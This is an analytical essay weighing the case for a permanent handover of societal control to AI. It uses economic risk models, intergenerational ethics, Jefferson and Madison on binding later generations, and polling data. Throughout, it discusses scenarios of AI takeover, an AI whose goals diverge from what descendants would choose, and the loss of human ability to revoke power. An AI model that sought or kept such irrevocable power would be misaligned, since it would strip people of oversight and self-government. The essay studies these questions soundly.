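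Until then, the plan relies on being able to turn back. In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, China builds new data centres in Canada and the United States builds new ones in Mongolia. If the agreement broke down, each country could quickly move to seize the other's data centres, so each would destroy its own chips rather than lose them. By the mid-2030s in the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, and everyone else lives on income that AI produces. Destroying the chips would then destroy most of the economy, so a government might hesitate even if it had the technical means and good reason to act.

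The pause could also fail. A commenter on *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of AI systems at the level of top human experts would produce superintelligence within a few years, long before 2040. In *AI 2040*'s default forecast, if development is unrestricted, superintelligence arrives only about two months after AI that outperforms top experts. If someone broke the agreement at that stage, other countries would have very little time to respond. They would also need to know how close companies were to that point. Mowshowitz reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, wants companies to tell governments how much of their AI development they have automated.

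Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which it uses to train its Claude models, also treats revocable and irrevocable power differently. Anthropic expects to let AI systems do more on their own as people come to trust them. But it regards giving them irrevocable, high-stakes power as a much larger step, which calls for extreme caution and which people should avoid for now wherever possible. Option value is a reason to wait while people are still learning about AI, and waiting leaves open whether they should take the step later. The constitution also warns that people could grant such power by accident. Training a company's own models to respect human oversight doesn't stop governments and businesses from becoming so dependent on AI that they can no longer withdraw the power they have given it.

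*Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return power voluntarily. They might conclude that people had handed over power by mistake, finish the limited task they were given, or realize that they could not go further without becoming untrustworthy. The essay therefore recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place during a handover. A reader replied that this isn't enough, because people who only review an AI's proposals gradually lose the ability to make such decisions themselves. Nobody would notice the loss while the AI was doing well, and maintaining human skills would look like a waste of money.

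The option to revoke a handover therefore helps only if people discover a fault before they lose the ability to take power back. Suppose a fault has a 5% chance of coming to light each year, the same rate as in Acemoglu and Lensman's example. If people also have a 5% chance each year of losing the ability to take power back, there is an even chance that they will discover the fault in time. In the dam example, acting at once was better than waiting if the chance of reversal was more than a third, so an even chance would be enough. If the yearly chance of losing the ability is 10%, the chance of discovering the fault in time falls to a third, and the advantage of handing over early disappears.

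## Economic models that weigh AI growth against catastrophe

Waiting for safer AI is worthwhile only if the danger it removes outweighs the benefits it postpones. To compare the two, several researchers have tried to estimate how large a risk of human extinction people should accept in exchange for much richer or longer lives. Their estimates range from almost zero to 97%, mostly because of different assumptions about how much better wealth can make a life and whose lives count.

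### Trading extinction risk for growth

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones lets people run a powerful AI for as many years as they like. Each year of use raises consumption by g, say 10%, and brings a chance x of killing everyone, say 1%. People who survive keep the higher consumption forever. If they run the AI for T years, expected welfare is

e^(−xT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT))/δ,

where e^(−xT) is the chance of survival, N is the number of people, and u(c) is the welfare from a year at consumption c. Death counts as zero. N and δ multiply the value of every choice by the same amount, so neither affects the best T.

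Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

x × y < g,

where y is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because official figures imply that a year of life is worth around $250,000 and a person consumes about $40,000 a year. A 1% chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% that the AI adds. As people get richer, extra money matters less to them and y rises. They should stop once it reaches g/x, which is 10 here.

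If η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, is 1, the value of a year of life relative to annual consumption rises so slowly that people should keep using AI until they are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and brings a 33% chance of extinction. If η is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk. If the annual extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, because the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain from growth.

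Rich people should also accept less risk than poor people. With η at 2, someone who consumes half the average has a y of 2.5 and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4%, while someone who consumes twice the average has a y of 13 and should accept at most 0.8%.

### Faster growth and longer lives

Jones's second model has a single risk of extinction at the moment people adopt the AI. If they survive, growth rises from 2% to 10% a year. They should accept any risk below

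1 − U₀/U_AI,

where U₀ is total welfare without the AI and U_AI is total welfare with it if nothing goes wrong. Jones discounts welfare at 2% a year in total. Half of that is people's 1% yearly chance of dying, and the other half is time preference after allowing for births.

With η at 2, a year's welfare is 7 − 1/c, where c is 1 today. People already have 6 of a possible 7 units, so even unlimited wealth could add only one more. The totals are

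U₀ = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.02) = 325

U_AI = 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + 0.10) = 341.7.

The largest acceptable risk is therefore 4.9%. The table also shows Jones's results for immediate, infinite wealth and for an AI that halves the death rate, raising life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

| η | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
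| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

Halving the death rate cuts the total discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, which makes the future a third more valuable. That would justify a 25% risk of catastrophe even if nobody became richer.

Jones then gives later years more weight by lowering time preference, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. If AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk of extinction at an η of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. The total discount rate is then 0.55% without AI and 0.05% with it, so the future with AI is worth about eleven times as much. Caring more about the future can therefore lower or raise the risk a person would accept, depending on whether AI lengthens lives.

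Much of that elevenfold increase comes from population growth. Jones keeps the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths mean more people in every later year. If people who lived longer had correspondingly fewer children, population would follow the same path with or without the AI. The acceptable risk at an η of 2 and Jones's original discount rate would then drop from 29% back to 4.9%.

### What extinction adds to individual deaths

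In a total like Jones's, births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares the risks of individual death and extinction by how much each adds to the discount rate. A purely selfish person doesn't care whether they die alone or with everybody else, so the two risks count equally. Someone who cares about their whole family line, and expects it to stay the same size, discounts only for extinction.

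For example, suppose the yearly chance of dying is 1% and the yearly chance of extinction is 0.1%. With no other discounting and constant welfare, the future is worth about 91 years to the selfish person and 1,000 years to the person who cares about their family line. Extinction is therefore much worse than everyone alive dying at different times, because it also prevents all later lives.

A permanent loss of human control resembles extinction in this respect, because births can't make up for it either.

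The paradox in Growiec and Prettner's title is that people who learn extinction is more likely than they thought have more reason to discount the future, and so less reason to invest in protecting it. For example, cutting the yearly risk from 0.2% to 0.1% adds 500 years to humanity's expected future, while cutting it from 1% to 0.9% adds only 11. The paradox disappears for measures that reduce the risk by a fixed proportion, since halving the risk doubles the expected future whatever the initial risk.

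### How much to spend on reducing the risk

People may also be able to make AI less dangerous before they adopt it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies put on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of American output per head. Jones notes that Americans gave up nearly 4% of output during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the risk of death was about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

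How much people should spend on safety also depends on how much the spending reduces the risk. In Jones's main example, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone at the end of ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year, which lowers the risk to 0.67%.

Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending, the value of life and the time available. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output a year. In a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it.

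These results leave out people not yet born. When Jones counts as many future people as are alive today, the average rises to 18.4%, and the best amount of safety spending in the main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5%. If the lives at stake in that example were worth a thousand times as much, the best amount would rise only to about 77%, because each extra dollar buys less safety than the one before.

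### A planner who can let AI take over

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) comes closer to modelling a handover. They assume that growth stays at about 1.75% a year if people keep making the important decisions, because human decisions slow everything else down. In their model, only an AI takeover, which includes people voluntarily giving up power, can raise growth to roughly 30%.

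Their scenarios depend on four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p₁), that it then takes over (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that goals which were right at first later go wrong and can't be corrected (p₄). The probability of doom is

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four are 50%, this comes to 19%. In one of the delayed disasters, the AI stops working after people have come to depend on machines they can't run themselves.

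A planner who wants what is best for humanity then compares the takeover with slower growth under human control. The table gives the results for AI growth of 30%. The second column shows how long humanity must survive after a takeover for the planner to accept it, if extinction is certain to follow. The last two columns show the largest risk of immediate extinction the planner would accept.

| Discount rate | Years before certain extinction, η = 1.5 | Immediate risk, η = 1.5 | Immediate risk, η = 1 |
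|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3,567 | 0.08% | 88% |
| 1% | 613 | 0.22% | 69% |
| 3% | 196 | 0.28% | 45% |
| 5% | 118 | 0.28% | 34% |

With η at 1, welfare has no ceiling, so a patient planner accepts a larger immediate risk for a much richer future. With η at 1.5, welfare has a ceiling, and ordinary growth eventually brings welfare close to it even without the boom. The boom therefore offers only a temporary advantage, and a more patient planner is more cautious because extinction would be a permanent loss.

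The 0.28% also depends on an assumption about how good life is today. Growiec and Prettner give life zero value at a subsistence minimum, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With η at 1.5, a year of life is then worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with 6 in Jones's model. Using Jones's figure instead, while keeping η, the discount rate and everything else the same, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

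Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to make the takeover safe. With η at 1 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, however, people who gave up that much would be back at today's consumption within seven years.

They warn that the actual decision may fall to a few political leaders or chief executives who are unusually willing to take risks. The choice could then be closer to the column for η = 1, even if most people's preferences are closer to 1.5.

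### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, leaves out everyone who doesn't exist yet. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, launching it lengthens the average life when

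(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below 97%. Bostrom compares this to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise be fatal.

The 97% comes from a choice between launching now and never launching. If safety research lowers the risk over time, it may be better to wait. Suppose the risk falls at a rate r, and let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly chances of dying before and after a successful launch. In Bostrom's basic model, people should launch when the risk reaches

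(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

With his figures for m₀ and m₁, this is about 19% if research cuts the risk by 10% a year. If research halves the risk each year, the figure is only 3.4%, because a short wait then reduces the risk much more.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligence exists, when people can test the actual system. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly, then pausing for some months or a few years before full deployment. Old, ill and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch. He also lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving research into secret military projects or creating a surveillance apparatus that outlasts the danger. He says the models alone don't support any particular policy.

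Critics have still read the paper as a case for speed. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Counting later generations leads to a very different answer. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated that each second of delay in settling our part of the universe prevents at least ten trillion lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, a delay of ten million years would lose only about 1% of the total, and would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of losing everything by one percentage point. Bostrom noted even then that someone who counts only existing people should care much more about speed.

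To compare the two views, suppose a launch today has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and research lowers that risk by 10% a year. Suppose also that life after a successful launch is so much better that the years before it hardly matter. If we count only people alive today, the drawback of waiting is that 2.5% of them die each year. The main drawback for someone who also counts future generations is the 0.1% chance each year of extinction from other causes.

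| Who counts | δ | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0 | 19% | 4 years |
| People alive today | 1.5% | 28% | 10 months |
| Everyone | 0 | 0.9% | 33 years |
| Everyone | 1.5% | 13% | 8 years |

With δ at zero, counting everyone lengthens the wait from 4 years to 33. With Nordhaus's δ of 1.5%, the wait grows only from 10 months to 8 years. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, likewise found that people who care about their own survival should take larger gambles than would be best for humanity. A selfish developer could therefore launch too soon after a safety technique lowers the risk somewhat.

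### Losses without a limit

All these results depend on the probabilities being known. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that uncertainty about extreme outcomes can matter more than the discount rate. His "dismal theorem" concerns fat-tailed probability distributions, in which the chance of a disaster shrinks only slowly as its severity increases.

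Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that consumption falls to a tenth of today's level, a 1 in 10,000 chance that it falls to a hundredth, and so on. With η at 3, an extra pound would be worth 1,000 times as much as today in the first case and a million times as much in the second. Multiplying each value by its probability gives 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, so the sum grows without limit. People should then pay almost anything to have a little more in the worst cases. Multiplying the sum by any fixed discount factor still leaves it infinite.

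Nordhaus (2010) replied that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat enough and an extra pound becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero. He objected that people don't behave as if this were true, since they spend only modest amounts to guard against asteroids that could end civilization. Robert Pindyck argued in 2011 that once we limit the value of an extra pound, a thin tail can sometimes justify stricter climate policy than a fat one. He added that society faces several possible catastrophes and can't spend most of its income on each. Weitzman (2011) answered that he was more committed to the basic ideas than to the technicalities.

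The theorem doesn't directly apply to a loss of human control, because people could lose control and still be rich. If we set σ, the ease of replacing control with wealth, at 0.5 and η at 1.25, losing all control makes welfare minus infinity, so any chance of it would outweigh any amount of wealth. But the infinite loss comes from the choice of σ rather than from evidence about control.

The duration of AI rule is a more plausible source of a fat tail. Suppose the chance that it lasts more than t years is 1/t, for t above 1. Its expected duration is then infinite, so without discounting or extinction risk, even a small yearly loss adds up to an infinite expected loss. But if δ and the yearly risk of extinction add up to just 0.1%, the expected loss is only about seven times the yearly loss. Discounting does keep the expected loss finite here, because the yearly loss is bounded and the fat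 tail is only in how long it lasts.

An AI could also keep people alive in conditions worse than death, and nobody knows how bad those could be. This possibility is a stronger reason to worry about extreme outcomes than the loss of control itself. But wars and dictatorships under human rule could be terrible too. If we allowed infinite losses under both AI and human control, we could no longer use expected values to choose between them.

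### A rich humanity without control

In Jones's models, the only bad outcome is death. Bostrom's basic model also counts survival as success, and he says the acceptable probability that a superintelligence has bad aims could be close to 100%, because such an AI might leave people alive. Growiec and Prettner group permanent disempowerment with extinction if the AI has bad aims, but subtract nothing for lost control if it governs well. None of these models assigns a separate value to a rich, healthy humanity that no longer decides its own future.

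To include that outcome in Jones's second model, we have to change U_AI. If adopting the AI means handing over control, each later year is worse by v, and the value of going ahead becomes

(1 − x) × (U_AI − v/D),

where D is the total discount rate, 2% in the original example and 1.5% with longer lives. If people would have lost control anyway at the rate λ, we divide v by D + λ instead.

People should refuse the handover if v is too large, even if the AI were certain not to kill anyone. The table shows the largest v they should accept, as a share of the value of a year of life today, when the AI brings 10% growth and λ is zero.

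| η | Same lifespan | Lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 63% | more than 100% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 33% |
| 3 | 2.0% | 29% |

In an experiment by Adserà, Arenas and Boix, the median American would need a 119% raise to give up free elections. If control is worth as much to people, and η is 2, its value is about 9% of the value of a year of life. A handover that brought only faster growth would then be a mistake even with no risk of extinction. If it also doubled lifespans, people should accept an extinction risk of up to 23%, compared with 29% if control had no value. If people would otherwise lose control at a rate of 2% a year, faster growth alone would justify a handover if the extinction risk were below 0.9%.

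The change is larger in Growiec and Prettner's model, because their planner gains little from extra wealth. With η at 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, losing 0.28% of the value of each year of life would cancel the benefit of a takeover by a perfectly benevolent AI.

To apply Jones's spending model to loss of control, we would replace the value of a whole life with the part that depends on control. If that part is 9%, avoiding a 1% chance of losing control is worth about $9,000 per person instead of $100,000. With Jones's other assumptions, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing to protect control. If they also count as many future people as are alive today, they should spend nearly 4% of output a year.

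Bostrom's model already has a place for lost control, since he allows the quality of life to differ before and after a launch. With quality q₀ before and q₁ after, launching at once is better than never launching when

x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

Halving the quality of life after a handover, q₁, lowers the acceptable risk only from 97% to 94%, because 1,400 years at half quality are still far better than 40 years at full quality. But if an AI under human control could stop ageing just as well, m₀ would equal m₁, and nobody should accept any risk of extinction for a handover that made life even slightly worse.

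## Whether one generation may bind all later ones

Giving lost control a value v means a large enough gain can always outweigh it. Some philosophers reject this approach for people's most basic interests. They hold that, whatever the discount rate, others may not take away something a person has a right to just because the total benefit would be larger.

### Rights as limits on the calculation

The political theorist Simon Caney argued in 2010 that climate change violates the human rights to life, health and subsistence. He deliberately defined these rights narrowly, so that they only forbid others to arbitrarily kill people, seriously endanger their health or deprive them of the means to live. Someone born in 2150 has these rights as fully as someone born today, which rules out pure time preference. Caney also objects to giving later harms less weight because later people will be richer,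 since a high average income does not help the people who drown or go hungry.

What we do today can violate the rights that future people will hold, even though they can't hold rights until they exist. Derek Parfit gives the example of someone who leaves broken glass in a wood. If it cuts a child a hundred years later, the delay doesn't excuse the person who left it.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing which generation they belonged to. He argued that they would agree on a "just savings" principle, under which each generation passes on enough capital, knowledge and culture to establish just institutions and maintain them. Once those institutions are secure, a generation has no further duty to make its successors richer. Rawls also ranked basic liberties, including the vote, above income, so a society that can sustain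 them may not trade them for wealth. On this view, a generation that handed control to AI for the sake of an economic boom would deprive its successors of institutions it owed them, and the extra wealth would not justify the loss.

Economists reply that every policy puts somebody at risk. If a policy raises each person's yearly risk of death by one in a billion, it will kill about eight of the world's eight billion people every year. A strict right not to die from other people's choices would forbid it, along with most roads and power stations. Anyone who permits some risks has to say how much risk is too much, and that is hard to do without weighing the risk against what people gain by taking it.

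The philosopher Henry Shue accepts this trade-off but limits it. In the 1990s he separated the emissions people need to survive from those they produce for luxuries, so that one person's luxuries don't count against another's life. In 2010 he argued that people should act against a possible disaster without waiting for exact probabilities if the loss would be massive, if they understand how it would happen and can see the conditions for it building up, and if prevention wouldn't cost too much. The last condition still compares costs with losses, but only roughly.

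The economist James, in *How to address sustainability risk in a dangerous universe*, likewise argues that our duty to pass on a thriving civilization doesn't depend on a discount rate. In the same way, we rule out murder without calculating its present value, then choose among the remaining options. James would use market discount rates only to find the cheapest way of meeting the duty. But he also writes of keeping risks to an "acceptable level", and to set that level people must again decide how much safety is worth.

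The economists' reply has less force against a full handover, because giving up control is the purpose of the decision, not a small risk that comes with it. Someone who thinks later people have a right to govern themselves can object without naming an acceptable level of risk. The harder problem for this objection is that people dying now also have a claim to life. In Shue's terms, most of a hundredfold increase in wealth is luxury, but a cure for cancer isn't. A rights-based argument would therefore leave out the increase in wealth and consider only the lives that an AI under human control could not save.

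### Jefferson, Madison and the debts of the dead

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison from Paris that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that people may use it while alive but have no power over it once dead. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead in just under nineteen years. He concluded that every law and constitution should expire after nineteen years, and that no generation should run up debts it couldn't repay in that time.

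One of Jefferson's examples closely resembles a handover of control to AI. Suppose Louis XV's generation had borrowed money from Genoese moneylenders, agreeing that France would pay interest forever, starting nineteen years later, and had spent it all on eating and drinking. Jefferson set the annual interest at 12⅝% of the original loan because £100 grows to about £252.70 in nineteen years at 5%, and 5% of that is about £12.63. At a 5% discount rate, the payments are therefore worth almost exactly what the moneylenders lent, so the bargain looks fair. Jefferson still denied that it bound later French generations, who had neither agreed to the loan nor enjoyed the money.

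Madison answered in February 1790 that the dead also leave improvements, and that people who enjoy them can fairly inherit the cost. A generation may even borrow mainly for the benefit of its descendants, as he thought Americans had done to pay for their revolution. He also feared that laws with an expiry date would unsettle property and set off a struggle each time they lapsed. He thought no society could ask everyone who came of age to approve every existing law, and that it was enough for people to tacitly accept the laws they left in place.

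Supporters of a handover can use the argument about improvements. If AI rule prevented a nuclear war, many descendants would owe it their lives, and control would be part of what they gave up for that benefit. Madison's argument about consent helps supporters less, because leaving a law in place shows acceptance only if people could have repealed it. After a permanent handover, people would live under AI rule whether they approved of it or hated it.

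Constitutions and debts leave later people more freedom than Jefferson feared. Amending the American constitution requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, but Americans have done it 27 times. Germany's constitution forbids any amendment that would abolish democracy, yet it allows Germans to replace the whole document. A government that inherits a debt can renegotiate it, inflate it away or refuse to pay. These steps can be slow and expensive, but later people can decide whether to take them. They could also repeal a constitutional ban on handing long-run control to AI.

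Earlier generations have done many things that nobody can undo, such as wiping out species and warming the climate. People who inherit a warmer planet can still decide together what to do about it, but after a handover an AI would decide for them. This difference weakens the argument, which a supporter might make, that a handover is one more such act. Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that even if a man could give away his own freedom, he could not give away his children's.

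### People who would not otherwise exist

Jefferson's French taxpayers seem able to complain that they would have been better off without the loan. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that this is often untrue of people born long after a decision, because the decision, like climate policy, also changes who is born. He asked how many people could say that they would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

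A handover to AI that changed where people lived, whether they worked and how long they stayed fertile would change which people were born. Within a century or two, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without it. A woman living in 2200 might have no say in where her civilization is going but still have a life well worth living. The handover would not have made her worse off, because without it she would never have been born. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

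Parfit thought it makes no moral difference whether a choice changes who will exist. If the same number of people will live either way, it is worse if those who live have worse lives than the others would have had. Opponents can use this principle to criticize a handover that has no identifiable victims, but supporters can equally use it to argue that AI rule would produce better lives. The principle doesn't cover a handover that also changes how many people live. Parfit looked for one that would, but had not found it by the end of *Reasons and Persons*.

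James Woodward replied in 1986 that we can violate someone's rights without leaving them worse off overall. In his example, an airline refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race, and the plane then crashes. The refusal saved his life but still wronged him. The woman in 2200 could likewise say that losing her vote wronged her. Parfit answered that people who are glad to be alive might waive a right that nobody could have respected without preventing their existence. But if she had grown up under AI rule and never seriously considered the alternative, it would be hard to know whether she had really waived hers.

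Another reply, developed by Edward Page for climate change, is that communities outlive their members. Norway will still be Norway in 2200, though every Norwegian will be different, so a handover could take self-government from a people that would have existed anyway. This reply works better for control than for climate, because the main UN human rights treaties already describe self-determination as a right of peoples. But it is unclear why a people's loss should matter if none of its members is worse off. The objection at least doesn't apply to children already alive, who would exist with or without a handover and would be the first to lose their say.

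### Government as a service

Scott Alexander thinks of government as a service, which people may automate if that serves them better. Most citizens already leave nearly all the work of governing to others. If what they want from government is safe streets, fair courts and competent hospitals, and an AI provides these more reliably than any ministry, it is fair to ask why a human has to be in charge.

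In the 1980s, the philosopher Joseph Raz made the idea more exact with his "service conception", in which an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. A wise and benevolent AI might pass that test more easily than any parliament. But Raz made an exception for matters in which deciding for oneself is more important than deciding well, and people who value control as an end in itself would say their civilization's direction is one of them. An AI could also stop passing the test after a permanent handover, and it would then keep its power without being legitimate.

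Customers can usually cancel a service, and their contracts don't bind their grandchildren. Alexander's argument therefore supports a President Claude with fixed terms better than it supports his God scenario, which people couldn't cancel. Someone also has to decide what counts as good service. Voters disagree about abortion, taxes and how much risk to take, and an AI that tried to satisfy everyone would still have to decide how much weight to give each person's wishes.

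Teslo (2026) objects on grounds of consent. In *Building an unpopular world*, Teslo argues that AI developers who put the chance of extinction at 10% are asking the public to accept that risk for a future most people don't want. Teslo also considers it unfair to impose something so momentous on the rest of humanity without giving people a say in shaping it.

Dean Ball of OpenAI objects to the belief that people have no choice. In a lecture at Harvard in October 2026, he described a "silent consensus" in the AI industry that machines will end up running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. He rejected "the forfeiture of human primacy" and pointed out that AI has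 put far fewer people out of work than believers in the consensus would have predicted five or ten years ago. But he conceded that if companies run by AI began to beat those run by humans, many founding principles of liberalism might have to go. His case for human primacy therefore rests partly on a forecast. Teslo's objection would stand even if the forecast failed, because winning in the market doesn't give a company's AI the right to govern anyone.

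Dario Amodei made no such allowance in his statement of November 2026. Mills quotes him as saying that people should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". Taken literally, "never" means that no gain in wealth or safety would justify the sacrifice, which is closer to Rawls's position than to any of the economic models.

Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, doubts that Amodei follows this rule. Lovely argues that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such powerful AI at all, and nobody has voted on that. Lovely also quotes a February interview in which Amodei said that elected governments might one day help write Claude's constitution, but that he wouldn't do this today because legislatures are slow. That puts efficiency ahead of legitimacy, though only for a document that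 a company can still rewrite. In September Amodei told CBS that he could imagine a group of democracies jointly overseeing the technology, but he worried that a single government might abuse it.

Legitimacy and self-determination can also conflict. If 70% of voters approved a permanent handover in a fair referendum, the decision would be democratic, but it would end self-government for everyone born afterwards. Even that majority would not be enough under either Amodei's rule or Jefferson's.

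### What people say about handing over decisions

A referendum of that kind would probably fail in the United States today. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 people chosen to represent American adults about the futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo reports that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed a future run by AI negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

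Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports on an October poll of American adults by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control. People under 30, who would live longest with the results of a handover, were more concerned about AI than people aged 60 or over.

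The questions in these polls cover different things. Someone can want the government to stop AI from getting out of control and still be happy to let a trustworthy AI set interest rates. Wanting humans to make all major decisions goes further than opposing a permanent handover. Experiments in which people weighed elections against income suggest that people who reject AI rule in a poll might change their minds if it came with a cure for a disease they had.

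*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compares five surveys of general attitudes to AI. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five, and the wording affected only the size of the gap. When the Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, 52% said they were more concerned than excited, 9% said they were more excited, and 37% chose the middle answer.

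Opinion outside the United States may differ. In 2021, IE University in Madrid asked 2,769 people in eleven countries, including China and the United States, about replacing some members of parliament with an algorithm. Among the Europeans, 51% were in favour, with support from about two-thirds of respondents in Spain and opposition from about two-thirds in Britain. The proposal covered only some seats, voters could later reverse the change, and many people who said yes may simply have been fed up with politicians. Even so, the Europeans were more willing to consider AI in government than the American polls suggest.

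Future generations can't be surveyed, but governments have made some promises to them. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as part of the wider Pact for the Future. Member states promised to protect the needs and interests of later generations, use long-term forecasting more when they set policy, and reduce the risks of new technologies while using their benefits. They plan to review their progress at a high-level meeting in the General Assembly session that begins in 2028. The declaration isn't legally binding, and it creates no rights that a court could enforce for people not yet born.

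A 1997 UNESCO declaration, also non-binding, is more directly relevant to a handover. In it, governments agreed on the importance of making every effort to ensure that future generations have full freedom to choose their political, economic and social systems. A permanent handover would break that commitment even if the AI governed well.

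## A handover decision worked through in numbers

A small example can combine the early gain, the lasting loss, the discount rate and the option of waiting in one calculation. It shows which assumptions change the answer, but its inputs are invented, so the results are not evidence about whether a real handover would be wise.

Let 1 be the welfare of a year of life today. A permanent handover raises welfare by 0.2 in each of the first thirty years, through earlier cures and faster growth. By then, people who had kept control and only delegated tasks to AI would have caught up. There is a 20% chance that the AI diverges from what descendants would choose, which lowers their welfare by 0.3 in every year from year 20 on. Without a handover, people would still have a 0.2% chance each year (λ) of losing control. The extinction hazard h is zero.

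### Now or never

The present value of the gain is

0.2 × ∫₀³⁰ e^(−δt) dt = 0.2 × (1 − e^(−30δ))/δ.

The expected loss is the 20% chance of divergence times 0.3 a year, or 0.06 a year:

0.06 × ∫₂₀^∞ e^(−(δ + λ)t) dt = 0.06 × e^(−20(δ + λ))/(δ + λ).

λ appears only in the loss, because early cures help people whether or not they would later have lost control.

| δ | Gain | Expected loss | Net value of handing over now |
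|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 | 28.8 | −22.8 |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 5.9 | 18.8 | −12.9 |
| 0.5% | 5.6 | 7.5 | −1.9 |
| 0.7% | 5.4 | 5.6 | −0.2 |
| 1.5% (Nordhaus) | 4.8 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 3% | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Refusing forever is worth zero, so if the choice is now or never, people should accept at Nordhaus's δ and refuse at Stern's. The decision switches at a δ of just over 0.7%. The gain hardly depends on δ, because all of it arrives within thirty years. But at Stern's δ, almost four-fifths of the discounted expected loss comes more than a century from now, compared with about a quarter at Nordhaus's.

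Expert opinion doesn't settle whether δ should be above or below 0.7%. The handover fails at 0.5%, the median δ in the survey by Drupp and colleagues, but passes by 1.6 at the mean of 1.1%. Averaging the results for Stern and Nordhaus with equal weights gives −5.3. Weighting each view in proportion to its δ, as Millner and Heal did in one calculation, gives 1.4.

### Waiting ten years

Now suppose people can wait ten years and will then know whether the AI would diverge. They accept it only if it would not, which has an 80% chance. People would still catch up in year 30, so the wait uses up ten of the thirty years of gain. Its value is

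0.8 × 0.2 × (e^(−10δ) − e^(−30δ))/δ.

The last row of the table covers people who learn nothing and hand over anyway. They face the full 20% risk, and any divergence starts in year 30.

| Choice | δ = 0.1% | δ = 1.5% | δ = 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never hand over | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hand over now | −12.92 | 2.32 | 2.97 |
| Wait, learn, then choose | 3.14 | 2.38 | 1.78 |
| Wait, learn nothing, hand over | −14.36 | 0.86 | 1.51 |

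At Stern's δ, acting now is clearly worse than refusing, but waiting brings a modest gain because people avoid a bad AI and still get two-thirds of the benefits of a good one. At Nordhaus's δ, waiting and acting now are almost equal. Waiting has an advantage of 0.06, which falls to about 0.01 after including a 2% chance that people lose control during the wait and can no longer choose. At a δ of 3%, acting now is clearly better.

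Ten years of research might also fail to answer the question. At Nordhaus's δ, waiting beats acting now only if the chance of an answer is above 96%. At Stern's δ, any chance of an answer makes waiting worthwhile, since people who learn nothing can still refuse the handover.

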